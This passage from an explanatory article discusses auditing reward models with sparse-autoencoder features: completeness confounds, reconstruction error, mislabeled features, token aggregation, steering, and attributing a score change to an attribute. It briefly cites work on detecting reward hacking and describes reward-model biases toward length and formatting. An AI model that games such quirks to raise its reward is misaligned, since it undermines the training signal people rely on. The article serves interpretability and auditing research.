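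The researchers then checked how else the high-reward and low-reward samples differed. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward samples and 69% of the low-reward ones. All of the high-reward samples closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward samples also had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the others. A classifier that used only length and these two signs of a finished answer would rank a random high-reward sample above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete.

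They also tried an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, but its features did not separate the groups. The clean separation therefore depended on training the autoencoder and choosing its features on the same samples the researchers used to test it. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by choosing features on some edited pairs and measuring them on others. This would not help with a change the rewriter makes in every pair, because the new pairs would contain it too.

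Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with BiasReducer, which trains one internal dimension to represent each of seven attributes, such as length and confidence. It learns from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that deliberately raise or lower an attribute. When they left out the natural differences, the dimensions still moved in the expected direction for nearly every rewrite. But the dimensions' average correlation with their intended attributes in ordinary responses fell from 0.55 to 0.17, and their association with the wrong attributes rose from 0.08 to 0.31.

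A dimension can respond correctly to every edit in a test and still be a poor measure of the attribute, because it may track something else that the rewriter changes at the same time. For verbosity and emoji, Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by subtracting the change produced by a matched control rewrite, which works like a neutral paraphrase. An auditor who tracks features could use the same control and ignore any feature that changes just as much when the rewriter doesn't change the attribute.

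BiasReducer also shows that recognizing an attribute is different from knowing how it affects the score. Correcting the reward models along the directions that the autoencoder used to rebuild each attribute improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Correcting them along the directions in which their activations varied with the attribute improved it by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

### Where the accounting breaks down

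A dictionary may have no feature for the change that matters. If no feature responds to misspellings, correcting them will alter the activations without appearing in the list. In the equation, the effect falls into the remainder $e$, so an auditor should always report its size. A small remainder is some reassurance, but two changes missing from the list would cancel if they had opposite effects.

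The remainder could also be so large that the rest is not useful. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reconstruction alone shifted scores by about as much as the ending "Hope this helps!" did in Wang and colleagues' audit of a related reward model. Some of the error should be the same for both texts in an edited pair and cancel in the subtraction, but nobody has measured how much. *IR$^3$* (2026), a study of ways to detect reward hacking, suggests a partial remedy, which is to train the autoencoder with an extra penalty on errors along the direction that the reward model uses to calculate the score.

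One concept may also be spread over several features. Suppose politeness raises the score by 0.50 points through ten features that contribute 0.05 each. A report that listed only contributions above 0.10 would leave out politeness. Grouping related features before applying the cutoff would help, but the auditor has to recognize which features are related.

Switching features off is also a weaker test when information is spread across many of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to change which verb a small language model preferred by copying the activity of five features from one prompt to another. This worked in none of 512 cases with a standard autoencoder for GPT-2, and in about 7% and 9% of cases with two modified versions. Five features evidently carried too little of the relevant information, so a similar test on a reward model might miss a change that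 affects the score.

Mislabeled features cause a different kind of mistake. SteerRM found a feature that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, but GPT-4o-mini had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". GPT-4o-mini also labeled another feature that responds to emphasis marks as referring to data structures and functions in programming. An auditor who sorted features by these labels would count changes in formatting as changes in content.

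Descriptions also tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably be just "Tom", and tests on the same data will confirm it. In an informal check of a subset of their features, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest covered text where the feature was inactive.

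Edited completions often differ in length, so the result depends on how the auditor combines a feature's activity across tokens. If each word counts as one token and a refusal feature has an activity of 1 on two words of the five-word refusal to discuss chemtrails, its average activity is 0.40. After the rewriter adds 13 words on which the feature is inactive, the average drops to 0.11, although the refusal is unchanged. The sum would be 2 both times, but the sum for any feature that is active in every sentence grows with length. The maximum would also be the same both times, but it would miss a feature that became active more often.

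When an edit only adds text at the end, the auditor can leave out the shared part and look only at the tokens that follow it. This works for most reward models because they use language models that process text from left to right, so new words at the end cannot affect the activations on earlier ones. When the rewriter has changed words throughout, the two versions have no such shared part to leave out.

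*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changes the set of active features more than small local edits do. Because even a harmless addition can change many features, the number of features that change is a poor measure of whether an edit made unintended changes.

Research on images has used a more refined measure of this kind. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calculates how concentrated an edit is across the $d$ dimensions of an image's internal representation. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in all the dimensions, the measure is

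$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\Delta\|_1/\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

where $\|\Delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single dimension changes and 0 if all of them change equally. An auditor could use the measure to compare two rewriters that make the same kind of edit. A high value would not show that the edit changed the right thing, since an edit that affected only a length feature would score a perfect 1.

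### Using features to make the edits

An auditor could also use features to produce the texts. Feldman and colleagues did this by steering, which means raising a chosen feature's activity while a language model writes. They steered each of 81 features in three language models at 25 strengths, producing 607,500 texts. As they raised the strength, some features became steadily stronger in the output, some hardly responded until they suddenly jumped, and others never responded. The researchers think extra steering is more likely to strengthen related concepts when it does not strengthen the intended feature in proportion.

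Steered texts can therefore have unintended changes too. The researchers try to adjust for these with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a text. A full embedding reveals almost perfectly whether a text has the target feature, which creates the overlap problem that Lin and colleagues described. To restore some overlap, Feldman and colleagues predict each number in the embedding from whether the feature is present, then subtract the prediction. In simulations, adjusting for what remained gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embedding.

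The subtraction can hide an unintended change from the auditor. If steered texts average 60 words and the others 40, the feature's presence predicts the extra 20 words. Subtracting that prediction makes both groups look equally long on average, but the reward model still scores the longer texts. The method can therefore adjust for length differences within each group but not for the difference between the groups, which is the unintended change the auditor worries about most. The simulations did not test this problem, because the researchers generated the outcomes from the embeddings left after the subtraction.

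### Whose features to use

An auditor can take the features from the reward model under test or from another model. Only the reward model's own activations let the auditor calculate gradients of its score and switch features off. Those activations also reflect quirks of the reward model that another model might lack. When the reward model is closed, the auditor has to use another model's features and estimate their effect on the scores by regression, which brings back the problem of several properties changing together.

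On test data similar to its training data, the fine-tuned detector of AI-written text scored 98.0 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, and a classifier built from the detector's own features scored 97.5. On a harder set of new texts, both dropped to about 75, while features from the original language model reached 88.9. The detector's own features reproduced its behavior, including its mistakes, while the original model's features were better for recognizing AI-written text. An audit should identify what the reward model responds to, even when the response is a mistake, so the reward model's own features are the better choice for explaining a score.

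Training a new autoencoder for every reward model takes time and computing power. Sun and colleagues avoided this by reusing autoencoders from the original language model, although the reconstructions became much worse after the first ten layers. The method suited their purpose because most of the format features were in the early layers. A change in tone or in the quality of an argument might appear only in later layers, where these autoencoders are unreliable.

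Reward models built on the same base model can also use the same features differently. Sun and colleagues found ten format features in a Skywork reward model. When they switched off those features in the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy on pairs with matching formatting fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. When they switched off features chosen for Tulu instead, accuracy was 73.6%. An auditor who reuses features found in another model should measure their effects in the model under test.

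A separate model's features are still useful as a second description of the text, alongside programs that count words and formatting marks. If these show a large change that the reward model's own features don't show, the auditor can test that change with a new edit. The planted-typo experiment would be a good trial of the whole procedure, since the auditor would know in advance which unintended change the features should reveal.

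### Which features belong to the attribute

Suppose tracking worked perfectly on the chemtrails refusal and divided a rise of 2.80 points as follows. The figures for the parts are invented.

| What the features respond to | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A referral to a mental health professional | +0.60 |
| Advice on what to do next | +0.80 |
| Concern for the user | +0.90 |
| Length | +0.50 |

The target attribute accounts for 21% of the rise if it includes only the referral, 50% if it also includes giving advice, and 82% if it includes concern as well. An auditor can't determine from the activations which figure is right, because that depends on what the auditor means by "suggesting professional help."

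The same choice arises when researchers try to correct a reward model. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) treats certain features as confounders, unwanted influences that distort the score, and adjusts for them. If one of those features is part of what makes an answer good, the adjustment removes a legitimate reason for a high score. The auditor should therefore publish the contribution of each group of features so that readers who define the attribute differently can regroup them.

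Some edits make unintended changes that no editor could avoid, such as adding length along with information. An auditor could try to separate the two by leaving the reward model's information features on and switching its length features off. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions that editing features in this way can put a model into a state that no natural input would produce. The reward model's score in that state might help to explain how the model works, but a language model in training is rewarded only for actual texts, in which the added information still comes with added length.
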